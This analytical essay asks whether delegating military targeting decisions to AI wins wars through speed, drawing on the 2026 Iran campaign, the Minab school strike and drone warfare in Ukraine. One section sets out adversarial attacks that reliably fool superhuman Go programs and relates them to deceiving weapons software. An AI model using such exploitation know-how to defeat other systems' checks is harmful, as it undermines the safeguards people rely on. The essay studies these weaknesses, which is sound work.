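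The table probably makes the machines look better than they would be in one way, because it assumes mistakes happen at a steady rate. If every ship runs the same software, a trick that fools one ship is likely to fool them all. A navy that expects to waste one missile in ten might waste one in ten in every battle, or none in nine battles and all of them in the tenth. Human crews also share habits and doctrine, but they are less likely to all make the same mistake at the same moment.

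### Critics of speed as a goal

Officers often speak of "decision advantage", meaning deciding better or faster than the enemy. In practice, speed tends to get more attention than quality. Owen Daniels, then at the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation, objected to this in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI* (2021), writing that quicker decisions are not always better and that a side can act too soon. For example, soldiers waiting in ambush who fire at the first truck they see let the rest of the convoy escape. They would do better to wait, even if software could have fired a minute earlier.

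Daniels also doubted that Boyd's loop applies much beyond its original setting, a duel between two pilots. An army contains thousands of people making different decisions at different speeds, and many of them depend on one another. A headquarters that can make a new plan every ten minutes still has to wait for fuel trucks. He added that talk of getting inside an enemy's loop can lead planners to assume that the enemy makes decisions the way they do. A government prepared to keep fighting without its air force, for example, may not care much how quickly its planes are destroyed.

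According to Michael Raska's *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* (2025), Boyd thought the real advantage lay in disrupting the enemy's orientation, or how it makes sense of events. Raska uses the air war over Vietnam to show what limits a pilot. American fighters carried the AIM-7 Sparrow missile, which succeeded less than 12% of the time, and rigid tactics often slowed their pilots' responses. In 1969 the US Navy set up the Top Gun programme, which gave crews realistic practice, and their results improved dramatically. Practice presumably made the crews quicker as well, so the case does not cleanly separate judgement from speed, but it suggests that a force can become faster by understanding the fight better.

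The most recent criticism of speed came in November 2026 from Sam White, deputy director of the Center for Strategic Leadership at the US Army War College. White (2026) thinks armed forces are turning Boyd's loop into a straight line without quite noticing. Software first merges observing and orienting, so that a pilot sees one finished picture instead of several sensor feeds. It then forecasts what the enemy will do. In the last stage, which White calls "predict-act", the system acts by itself once its confidence in a prediction exceeds a preset threshold.

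In Boyd's loop, the result of each action feeds back into how the commander sees the situation. White argues that a predict-act system loses this feedback, since it forecasts what will happen without necessarily identifying the causes. An enemy could feed it false signals that provoke a predictable response. It would also fail to predict events unlike anything in its training data. He points to the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another wiped out roughly a trillion dollars in minutes.

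White's examples of systems already in use include the Aegis and Phalanx defences on ships, Israel's Iron Dome and Ukrainian drones that steer themselves through the last part of an attack when the enemy jams them. These systems lose the ability to correct themselves in different ways. A ship's defences can detect that a missile is still flying and shoot at it again, but they cannot easily reconsider whether the object was a missile in the first place. With the drones, the loss depends on whether a person picked the target before the software took over. If so, the military has automated the steering but left the decision to attack with a person.

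A reader commenting under White's article objected that he had misread Boyd. The reader argued that orientation shapes everything else in the loop, including what people notice, so software can't merge it with observation, and software that gives a clearer picture improves only observation. This objection makes White's worry somewhat worse, because an army could buy such software and believe that it also understood the situation better.

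White wants to keep the speed but have commanders set the required confidence level in advance, close to certainty in an ambiguous confrontation and lower when a ship under attack must react fast to survive. He also proposes teams that try to fool their own side's systems, and restraint as the default when the software is unsure. The confidence score is the weak point, because a good deception produces a high score and passes even a strict threshold that stops uncertain judgments. The same commenter noted that the score reflects training data and assumptions that people chose months or years before the battle.

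Some critics of delegation accept that it would be faster. In *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2* (2026), written for the US National Defense University, Murray, Annett and Giordano argue that machines should do most of the observing, orienting and acting at machine speed. They would keep the decision to use force with a person because handing it over would sacrifice accountability, which they call "an unacceptable exchange". This objection is moral and political, so a commander who cares only about winning the next battle would have no reason to accept it.

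Ray Ramos objects on practical grounds in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026). In 2009 he led an American Ranger platoon in a 27-hour firefight in the Afghan mountains. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated an approaching enemy, so he authorised fire. The shots hit the wrong position and wounded two Rangers. He concludes that software should have pointed out contradictions to him, but that a person should keep the decision in close ground combat. His story describes a human error and doesn't show that a machine would have done worse.

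Ramos's argument about where machines fail is stronger. He allows that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. A ruined street is full of civilians, wreckage and people trying to look like something else. The salvo model also fits badly there. A missile salvo can disable a fleet, but a burst of fire in a street seldom stops the enemy from shooting back. Delegating targeting decisions to machines is therefore most useful in many of the same settings where they are least likely to pick the wrong target.

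### A fast war against Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Within 24 hours they had struck more than 1,000 targets and killed the country's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to Tom O'Connor's Newsweek article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck by US forces in the first 38 days, including over 2,000 command-and-control sites and 1,500 air defence sites, according to Michael Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). That total averages about 340 targets a day, roughly a third of the number struck on the first day.

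Much of the work behind that fast first day was done earlier. American officials had been developing potential targets in Iran for several years and reportedly added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, which draws on The Washington Post.

The main software was Palantir's Maven Smart System. It combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture. It also proposes which unit should attack a target, with which weapon and from which direction. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that commanders used to consult eight or nine systems for this and could now do it in one, by clicking on a screen. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that the system cut planning from hours or days to minutes.

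Maven also included Claude, a language model from Anthropic, which officers could use to list targets of a certain type, such as radar stations, and rank them by importance. According to Klare, the system could read the damage reports after a strike and produce a new list within minutes. Press accounts differ on how far Claude chose the targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that it does not create targets directly but helps to identify points of interest, though an officer given a ranked list of these points might see no difference between them and suggested targets.

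None of this removed humans from the engagement decision. Officers were supposed to review every target before anyone ordered a strike. The campaign is therefore evidence about speed in general, and only indirect evidence about delegation. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation, said the software helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", which is the sort of benefit Boyd's followers expect.

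The pace of the strikes, a thousand targets in a day or one every 86 seconds, did not by itself rule out careful checking by people, at least for buildings that had been on a list for years. The United States had weeks to prepare. Checking each target for five minutes would take about 83 hours of work in total, which a dozen officers could do in seven hours. If a serious check took an hour, 25 people could check all the targets in a working week.

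### The school at Minab

On the first morning, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Three missiles struck the compound, according to a legal analysis by Just Security. After the first strike, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and called their parents to collect them, and the second missile hit that room. Weapons experts thought the fragments came from Tomahawks, which only the United States was known to be using in the war. Reported death tolls range from just over 150, including at least 123 children, in Kyle Torpey's *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (2026), to 182 in Iranian state media.

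The school building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Amnesty International's study of satellite images, described by Air Force Times, found that a wall was built to separate the school from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. The school had a website, and pictures from 2018 show brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. China's state broadcaster CCTV, summarising a Bloomberg investigation, reported that an American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database.

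There were other chances to catch the mistake. Three people told CNN that officials, for reasons of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The warnings appeared in the software the Pentagon uses to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Semafor notes that the human reviewers who came later would have seen no reason to doubt that this was a military site unless they compared old and new satellite images.

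AI's role is less clear. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and spoke of "human error in wartime". In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg about a series of preventable failures, including overreliance on AI. CCTV reported that some staff at US Central Command had expected Maven to flag old or contradictory information. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence.

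These accounts can all be true. The target came from an old military record, so the software does not seem to have invented it. People seem to have relied on the software to find an error that its maker says it was never meant to find. It is still unknown outside the Pentagon how much that reliance mattered compared with the lost note and the ignored warnings.

The Pentagon has been slow to settle the question. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that it had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school. In July, CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that commanders had held off for months on ordering a standard review of the intelligence. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) reported that the investigation was nearly finished by October, but that advisers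 to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told staff to hold it until after the November elections at the earliest. The public evidence therefore comes mostly from anonymous officials.

Whatever the outcome of the review, letting a machine make the final decision would not have saved the school, because a machine working from the same record would also have fired. Someone needed to look at a recent photograph, and there was plenty of time to do so because the building had stood there for years. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. Speed had some value on the first day, before Iran could scatter its forces. But planners can prepare a surprise attack on a thousand fixed sites slowly and check every site beforehand.

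Minab also shows that the salvo model leaves out harm to civilians. Hughes's equation counts a wrong decision only as a wasted missile. By that measure, the strike on the school wasted three American missiles, very few in a campaign of 13,000 targets. A military that judges its targeting software by how many enemy weapons it destroys per day would hardly notice such an error. Natalie Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that the human approval meant to catch such errors may not be enough either.

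### What did the tempo achieve?

According to Klare, American officials believed that choosing new targets so quickly let them keep disabling Iranian forces and stop Iran from rebuilding them. The number of strikes on air defences and command posts makes this plausible for the first weeks.

Nine months later the war was still going on. Khamenei's son had replaced him, and Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that tried to pass through the Strait of Hormuz, which it had effectively blockaded. President Trump and Vice President Vance acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to their party's losses in the November elections. Former officials told O'Connor that the software had largely worked as designed. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

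In terms of the salvo model, the opening strikes did not remove Iran's ability to retaliate. An attacker can silence a fleet of four ships by disabling all four, but Iran is a large country that could replace its leader and keep enough weapons to threaten shipping. To close a strait, it needs only to frighten most shipowners. A campaign against such an opponent looks more like Fiske's gun battle than Hughes's missile exchange, because each day's strikes do some damage and the other side fights on with what is left. A head start of a few minutes or even days then matters much less.

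One war cannot prove the general point. Nobody knows how the campaign would have gone at half the speed, and it might have gone worse. The United States was also much stronger than Iran, so its early successes are weak evidence of what a small lead in speed would do between equals. Still, it planned far faster than Iran for months, so conditions were very favorable for speed alone to decide the war, if it can.

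Israel's war in Gaza is the nearest comparison. Lavender, the system whose suggestions officers reportedly approved too fast to check, flagged people as suspected militants. Such targets take longer to verify than the one at Minab. A recent photograph can show that a building has become a school, but judging whether a man belongs to an armed group means weighing evidence such as his contacts and phone use. There was also usually less reason to hurry, since few of the people on such a list were about to fire at anyone. Israel had overwhelming air superiority and software that supplied targets quickly, yet Hamas survived to agree to a ceasefire in October 2025, two years after the war began.

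## What can the slower side do to cancel the advantage?

A side that decides more slowly than its enemy can reduce the value of the enemy's speed with offsets, which are countermeasures that don't copy the faster system. Each offset disrupts a step of the kill chain. An attack fails if any step fails, so multiplying the steps' success rates gives its rough chance of success. If finding, identifying, tracking, deciding and striking each succeed 90% of the time, about 59% of attacks succeed. If the defender cuts one step's success rate to 30%, only about 20% of attacks succeed, however fast the attacker completes the rest. The attacker then needs three times as many attacks and as much ammunition to do the same damage.

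Most of the evidence on offsets comes from the war between Russia and Ukraine, where both sides have tried many of them since 2022, mostly against drones.

### Hiding, scattering and dummies

The easiest way to frustrate a fast attacker is to give it few targets. Kasapoğlu writes in *Ukraine's Drone War*, a report for the Hudson Institute in Washington, that both armies in Ukraine now move in small, scattered groups because drones watch them almost constantly. Russia often sends two to five men forward at a time. A commander can order this the same day and needs no new equipment, but scattered troops find it hard to attack. David Axe wrote for CEPA, another Washington think tank, that in the months before the winter of 2025–26, Russian units left their armoured vehicles behind to save them from drones, which limited how far and fast the troops could advance after breaking through.

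That winter the Russians tried to regain mobility by attacking in fog, since most Ukrainian drones still had daylight cameras. This worked for some weeks from October, and in early November their vehicles broke into Pokrovsk. Ukraine then fitted thermal cameras to many of its drones. Russian gains peaked at about 27 square miles a day at the start of December and fell to four a day by the end of the month. Axe credits the cameras, though Russia also had 35,000 killed and wounded that December, which would slow any army. Fog costs nothing and works about equally well against human and automated targeting because it blinds the camera, but the attacker can't choose when it comes.

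Software has an edge in searching for whatever is visible, because it can watch many video feeds at once. Danylo Tsvok, who runs the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, says its video software detects about 70% of enemy hardware and takes roughly 2.2 seconds per target, according to The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026). Tsvok is in charge of spreading the software's use, though he does not sell it. If his figure is right, the software misses about 30% of enemy hardware, and making it faster would not fix that.

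The slower side can use dummies to disrupt the next step, identification. Both armies put out inflatable tanks and false gun positions, which confuse software and human operators alike, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The study, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, also reports that AI can see through decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, provided its developers keep retraining it on new images. Both claims can be true if software does well against dummies it has seen before and badly against new ones. In that case, an army that relies on dummies would have to keep changing them.

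### Jamming and the replies to it

The standard weapon of the war is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft carrying explosives. Its pilot wears goggles that show the view from its camera. The picture and the pilot's commands travel by radio, so the enemy can stop the drone by drowning out the signal. CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that protect a circle of 200–300 metres around something valuable, and larger ones that cover much wider areas. Jamming is quick to set up and works against many drones at once, but it also interferes with the jamming side's own drones, as the commander of Ukraine's drone forces has complained.

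Drone makers responded to jamming by changing frequencies. In 2023 most FPVs used two bands, around 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 they were spread across roughly 300 to 1,200 megahertz, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an Australian Army study based on 38 interviews with soldiers, manufacturers and other specialists. A jammer that spreads its power over ten times as many frequencies puts only a tenth as much into each. Molloy found that neither side's jammers along the front could cover the whole range.

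Drones that trail a hair-thin optical fibre came next. The fibre carries the pilot's commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist, first documented a Russian one on 7 March 2024, and Ukraine had its own version a week later. A Ukrainian manufacturer told Molloy that his company had built one in 2022 but gave up because the cable then cost $1,000 for 500 metres. By January 2026 these drones typically flew 15–25 km, and later reports put some at 40–50 km. As a rough guide to how common they are, StrategyPage's *Ukrainian Attack Drones Outclass Russian Models* (2026) reports that 32% of Ukrainian drones and 24% of Russian ones use fibre.

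The spool of fibre is heavy, so the drone can carry less explosive, and the fibre catches on trees. In the woods of Russia's Kursk region the drones had to fly slowly, and Ukrainian soldiers shot them down with shotguns. Shotguns are cheap, an army can hand them out in days, and they work equally well whether a person or a computer is flying the drone. But a soldier has to be close, see the drone in time and keep his nerve.

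Fibre also weakens the argument that jamming forces a military to delegate targeting, because a pilot connected to the drone by cable can see the target, choose it and steer all the way to it. Other responses to jamming also keep a pilot in control. One of Molloy's interviewees described sending a fibre drone ahead to destroy the jammer so that ordinary radio drones could follow. Russia has fitted drones with mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay the signal, according to The Strategist.

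### What terminal guidance adds

The other main reply was to let software fly the last part of the attack. The pilot finds a target on the screen and flips a switch, and the drone's computer tracks the target and steers into it. CSIS reports that drones lock on at about 1 km on average in combat and at up to 2 km in good conditions, well outside a 300-metre jamming circle. At 60 km/h, the drone crosses those last 300 metres in 18 seconds. The pilot may be unable to call it off during that time, but a person has still chosen the target, so the military has not delegated that decision.

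CSIS's interviewees gave the following success rates. The last column is simple division.

| Small attack drones | Attacks that succeed | Drones needed per success |
|---|---|---|
| Most missions, steered by hand | 10–15% | 7–10 |
| Highly skilled pilots, steered by hand | 30–50% | 2–3 |
| With terminal guidance | 70–80% | 1.3–1.4 |

These are estimates by users and sellers, not results from a controlled trial. People from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies, some of which make guidance systems, agreed on the 70–80%. CSIS calls this a three- to fourfold improvement over an ordinary rate of 10–20%. Compared with highly skilled pilots, the improvement is closer to twofold. Much of the software's effect, then, is to let an ordinary soldier fly better than an expert after half an hour to a day of training.

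Reports of how well AI drones perform also conflict. Two manufacturers told CSIS that their systems could hit vehicles moving at 64 and 80 km/h, but Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that AI drones "can't hit moving trucks yet". The Strategist notes that many firms rushed out targeting systems earlier in the war and that some did not work well. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law sells guidance modules, has called for standard tests of how such drones perform in battle. His cheapest module costs $150, so it can pay for itself even if it performs much worse than advertised.

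The best evidence that AI guidance works is probably that both armies keep buying it. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who flew FPV drones in eastern Ukraine for six months from late 2024, came away disillusioned, largely because of jamming. In *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, Axe (2026) writes that AI guidance has since largely solved this problem. The technology spread to short-range drones in 2025 and longer-range ones in 2026, and since that spring they have hit Russian supply convoys relentlessly.

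The defender can jam at longer range, so that the drone loses contact before the pilot has picked a target. If radio waves spread freely, the power needed rises with the square of the distance, so a jammer that reaches 1 km instead of 300 metres needs about 11 times the power, and one that reaches 2 km needs about 44 times. The longer range also disrupts more of the defender's own drones. And if the jamming works, the attacker has a new reason to let the drone choose its own target.

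A defender can also deploy dummy vehicles and use hit rates to estimate how many it needs. If guided drones succeed 75% of the time and there are four convincing dummies for every real vehicle, only one attack in five goes to a real vehicle, and only 15% of all attacks hit one. That is about the success rate ordinary pilots managed by hand. Those pilots would also waste attacks on dummies, so guidance would still be worth having. But if a dummy costs less than a drone, each dummy that draws an attack costs the attacker more than the defender.

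### How long does each advantage last?

Samuel Bendett, a drone specialist at the American research organisation CNA, said the cycle of new drones and new defences takes two weeks to three months, according to CEPA. Molloy found that makers of long-range drones need four to six weeks for a major change and make smaller changes in between. The Modern War Institute at West Point judges that each innovation brings a shorter advantage than the one before.

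These figures measure how long it takes to develop a response, and supplying it to a whole army takes much longer. Ukraine matched the Russian fibre drone in a week, yet Jajcay's team was still losing drones to jamming almost a year later. The manufacturer who had built a fibre drone in 2022 told Molloy that fibre production grew from nothing only in 2024 and 2025. An offset can therefore keep working long after the enemy has learned how to beat it.

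The delay between a new weapon's first use and its use in large numbers sometimes helps the defender more. An article in The Cipher Brief argues that Russia watches for Ukrainian innovations and mass-produces countermeasures, so it already has them by the time a new Ukrainian technology reaches the front in quantity. If so, being first brings a few weeks of advantage with a small number of weapons, and lets the enemy see them.

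Engineers can respond to countermeasures by changing the software, without building a new aircraft. Tsvok says that AI systems need constant updates to cope with conditions at the front, and he regards Ukraine's quick update cycle as a strength. But the updates depend on current pictures of what the enemy is doing, which an army collects daily only when it is at war. A military that delegated targeting decisions to software in peacetime would probably first face serious countermeasures on the first day of a war.

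### How much autonomy is in use, and why

By late 2026 both sides routinely use drones that navigate, recognise targets and steer themselves into them. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) reports that weapons that choose their own targets are not yet widespread on the battlefield, but she thinks hundreds or thousands could plausibly be in use within a few years.

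In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly two million it built that year, according to CSIS. By August 2026, Tsvok counted more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems in use at the front. A defence source told the military publisher Janes that Ukraine had used over 10,000 Hornet drones in three months and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). The number did not come from the manufacturer, an American company founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. That is about 3,300 Hornets a month, compared with the 200,000 or more drones a month that Molloy gives for Ukraine in 2025. But the Hornet flies more than 200 km, so each one may matter more than an FPV drone.

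It is much harder to find out how often a machine picks the target. Janes lists the Hornet as able to detect, track and engage targets by itself, but we can't infer from that how many crews let it. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site, reported that an analysis of the wreckage showed the drone had chosen its own target. The report introduces an interview with the communications director of The Fourth Law, which benefits from interest in such weapons. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* reports that Ukrainian forces intercepted a V2U, another Russian drone that selects its own targets, near Pokrovsk in October 2025.

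Frontliner also describes swarms and interceptors fighting each other while people only watch, which is hard to reconcile with McAuliffe's account. Euromaidan Press' earlier *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* concluded from more than a dozen interviews that no weapon yet did everything from navigation to the strike without a pilot. Most likely, a small minority of drones now make engagement decisions, but nobody has published a count.

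The reasons for adopting autonomy matter more here than the totals. Ukraine's race with Russia centres on keeping weapons working under heavy jamming, according to Associated Press' *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies*. Tsvok told the same agency that Ukraine also needs "to be faster than the enemy in decision-making". Hunder, in *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*, reports that Tsvok expects AI systems to form networks that speed up decisions across the battlefield, so when he talks about speed he mostly doesn't mean drones that fire by themselves.

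The two motives overlap where drone links are delayed. CSIS reports a delay of two to three seconds on some links, during which a truck at 60 km/h moves 33 to 50 metres. Automating the steering is enough to solve this problem, as it is with other radio delays.

Ukraine therefore suggests that armies may delegate targeting decisions to machines because an enemy has cut the link between a weapon and its operator. It is only weak evidence that they must delegate to be fast. A treaty or promise that dealt only with speed would not remove the incentive to delegate when links are cut.

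### Fooling the machine's judgement

Jamming and dummies interfere with the information a weapon receives. A cleverer countermeasure is to give the weapon accurate information and exploit how it will react. White's worry about false signals that provoke a predictable response is about this kind of exploitation, and the best-documented example comes from the board game Go.

By 2022, programs such as KataGo played Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This program did not play Go well, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength by luring it into blunders. In the best-known trap, KataGo builds a ring of stones and does not defend it while its opponent surrounds the whole ring, until it is too late to save it.

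The attack also worked against other superhuman programs without further training. Human experts could learn it and consistently beat the programs without a computer's help. Training KataGo against the attack did not remove the underlying weakness.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tried harder to repair it, using training on hand-built examples of the trap, repeated rounds of training in which attacker and defender improved in turn, and a different neural network design. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but none stopped a new attacker trained against the repaired program. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring. The experiments are two to four years old, and today's programs may do better. The results still show that a machine can be much better than people on average and have a weakness that a much worse player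 can use every time.

Some of this carries over to weapons. One trick may fool every drone that runs the same software, or every ship in a fleet. If soldiers can carry out the trick unaided, it is easy to spread, perhaps as an instruction about how to park trucks. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that AI systems often perform badly outside their training data, and that a military testing a weapon does not know what the enemy will do to it. Go was a favourable case for the defenders because the rules never change and KataGo could see the whole board.

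Other features of the Go attack are harder to reproduce. The attacking program could practise against KataGo as often as it liked, but an enemy has to capture a drone and get its software running. Ukrainian firms encrypt their drone software, and CSIS describes one guidance system that needs a PIN before each mission. The attack also worked on other Go programs, which suggests that an enemy might be able to practise on a similar system instead, but nobody knows whether that holds for weapons. An army also has to arrange real vehicles in mud and changing light, which is less exact than placing stones on a board.

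Being fooled once also matters less to a drone's owner than it did to KataGo, which lost the whole game. The owner loses one drone and can send another with a person steering it. Once the owner has seen the trick, it can also start training against it, even if the repair is imperfect. This sort of deception is therefore most useful when a side saves it for a single large attack, and when the other side's defences can't hand control to people in time.

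Deception is the only offset that clearly works better against machines than against people. People can be fooled too, but after being fooled twice, most become suspicious of everything. The materials may cost very little. The difficulty is finding a trick that works, which could take an afternoon or never happen.

### Armour, interceptors and numbers

Armour can still protect the defender after the attacker has found the right target and decided to fire. Crews can weld extra plates or cages onto a vehicle in days, though the weight slows it down. At present, armour may work slightly better against machine-guided drones than against those flown by skilled pilots. CSIS found that guided drones usually hit a tank but cannot reliably hit its weak spots. A skilled pilot with a working link can aim for the thinnest armour. This gap will probably close as the software improves.

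The slower side can exhaust a defence that reacts faster than any human by launching large numbers of cheap weapons. According to Kasapoğlu, a Russian Shahed attack drone costs $20,000 to $30,000, while the Western missiles that shoot it down cost $450,000 to $3.7 million each. Russia launched more than 8,000 such drones and decoys in May 2026. A defender that needed one missile for each would spend more than $3.6 billion in a month, even at the lower price and however fast it made decisions.

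Ukraine made interception cheaper by using small drones that ram or shoot down other drones. These cost $1,000–5,000 each, according to Molloy. Soldiers thought the idea impossible when an instructor proposed it in 2023, but in February 2024 a Ukrainian unit brought down a fixed-wing drone this way for the first time. By May 2026, Ukraine was stopping 92% of the Shahed-type drones with a combination of interceptor drones, guns, missiles and jamming. If that rate applied to all 8,000, about 640 got through, enough to seriously damage a power grid. But Ukraine could now afford to shoot several times at each incoming drone.

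Bigger raids do not always get a larger share of their drones through. In 2025 the hit rate fell to about 5% in some very large raids deep into Ukraine, but was 40–50% when Russia sent 100 to 200 drones a day, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*. At those rates, 800 drones would score 40 hits and 150 drones would score 60 to 75. Big raids may contain more decoys and fly past more defences, so the lower hit rate does not show that sending more drones is ineffective. But a state planning to overwhelm a fast defence cannot assume that doubling the number of drones will double the damage.

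The main objection to relying on offsets is that some of them, such as interceptors, require automation themselves. The Strategist reports that Russia now has jet-powered attack drones and that Ukraine has answered with faster interceptors that use AI guidance for the final approach. Azhnyuk, who wants to sell such systems, told the BBC in *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* that a computer can see the target sooner than a person and manoeuvre better. In the same article, Ukraine's deputy defence minister said that a fully automatic interceptor did not yet exist, though some devices had parts of it. When hundreds of drones arrive together, the wait for human approval might well lead a country that has not delegated targeting decisions to machines elsewhere to do so in its air defence.

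The slower side can sometimes field weapons in large numbers without automating them. Ukraine had almost no navy left by March 2022. It built small explosive boats in workshops, steered them by satellite link, and made its first publicly reported attack with them that October. Kasapoğlu reports that Ukraine's forces have since destroyed or damaged about 30% of the naval forces built around Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Keeping people at the controls let Ukraine field the boats sooner than it could have developed and certified autonomous ones. But the boats depend on the satellite link, so an enemy able to cut it would take away most of the advantage.

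### The easiest and hardest advantages to offset

Weapons that depend on an open radio link are the easiest to offset, because a portable jammer is cheap and works immediately. Jamming does not work against weapons that no longer need the link. It can therefore make delegating targeting decisions to the weapon more attractive, although an operator can also avoid jamming by controlling the weapon through a fibre-optic cable.

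Of the advantages that delegation itself brings, faster attacks on ground troops look the easiest to offset. Troops can scatter within hours and put out decoys within days, and every shot at a decoy wastes the time the machine saved. The defender has to keep changing its methods, because a trick may work for only weeks once the enemy has seen it, but the defender can start with very little money and no advanced technology.

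A fast defence against missiles in open air or over water is the hardest advantage to offset. Incoming missiles have few places to hide, and a navy that wants to overwhelm the defence must buy large numbers of missiles or good decoys years in advance. Software also saves time in planning, which a military can gain without delegating targeting decisions to machines. This advantage is hard to take away too, because the computers can sit far behind the front, where jammers on the front line won't slow them down. The enemy can still corrupt the images the computers use or try to break into their network.

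## How quickly do rivals copy a speed advantage?

If the slower side cannot cancel its enemy's speed, it can try to match it by also delegating engagement decisions to software. To do this, it needs the weapons and the software that runs them. It also needs an organisation that can use them, with commanders who know when to trust the software and crews who can keep it updated. Finally, it needs enough data and testing to know that the software picks the right targets.

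Rivals can copy some parts of a speed advantage much faster than others. A spy can copy a program in minutes, but retraining an officer corps takes years. Stolen data may not help much, because data on Russian tanks in Ukrainian fields can't train software to recognise landing craft in the Taiwan Strait. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues more broadly that commercial AI succeeds under favourable institutional conditions that war may not provide. An online shop can train its software on millions of ordinary purchases, and its customers rarely try to deceive it. An army gets its best data by fighting, so a rival at peace may have no good way to catch up. A rival that steals a program also gets its weaknesses, which the original owner is well placed to know.

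The decision to delegate is much easier to copy than the ability to do it well. Michael Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, points out that a Reaper drone with a remote pilot and one flown by an algorithm would look the same from outside, because only the software differs. Altmann and Sauer write that autonomy might require only a checkbox on the operator's screen. A state that has built and tested an automatic mode, but still has a person approve each shot, could therefore follow its rival within hours. In a long war, this would shorten the rival's lead. But the state would be too late if the rival's first salvo had already disabled its fleet, as can happen in Hughes's model when ships carry many missiles and few defences.

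### Money and reorganisation

Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that how fast a military innovation spreads depends on how much money and reorganisation it demands. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. The money needed depends on the price of each weapon and on whether civilian customers also pay to develop the technology. Reorganisation is hardest when an innovation changes what a military sees as its main job or threatens the people at the top, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

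An expensive innovation that fits existing habits tends to help countries that are already rich and powerful, while one that requires a military to reorganise can shift power towards a newcomer. Britain's navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but because it was the best in the world at using battleships, it wanted aircraft mainly to spot targets for their guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and used carriers as floating airfields, which transformed naval warfare. The Soviet Union tried for decades to copy this and failed, and by 2018 China was only starting to become competent at carrier operations after 20 years of work.

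In 1940 Germany, Britain and France all had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft. Horowitz attributes Germany's large edge to the way it combined them. If the advantage from delegating targeting decisions to machines also depends on how a military uses its equipment, a rival could copy every drone and still be years behind. The inventor could also lose its lead by using the new weapons as slightly better versions of the old ones.

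Horowitz expects software that searches drone video to meet little resistance because it threatens nobody's career, whereas swarms that replace crewed aircraft threaten many careers. His example of a threatening system is the X-47B, an experimental American drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself. The US Navy chose to buy a refuelling drone for its crewed jets rather than an armed successor to the X-47B.

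In his account, military AI will also spread faster if it is close to commercial AI, because companies in many countries will develop or copy it. Being first will then bring little advantage. If the important programs have no civilian use, the first military to build them could keep a large lead. Image recognition is close to commercial AI, though a weapon needs extra protection against hacking and deception. A program that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed has no obvious civilian equivalent.

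General-purpose AI has spread quickly so far. Project Ploughshares' *DeepSeek and the reality check for military AI* says that analysts put China several years behind the United States in military AI until the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. As of late 2026, the best Chinese models that anyone can download trail the leading American models by some months. But a language model nearly as good as an American one does not give China a working system for directing a battle, so the gap in such systems could be much larger, or could favour China.

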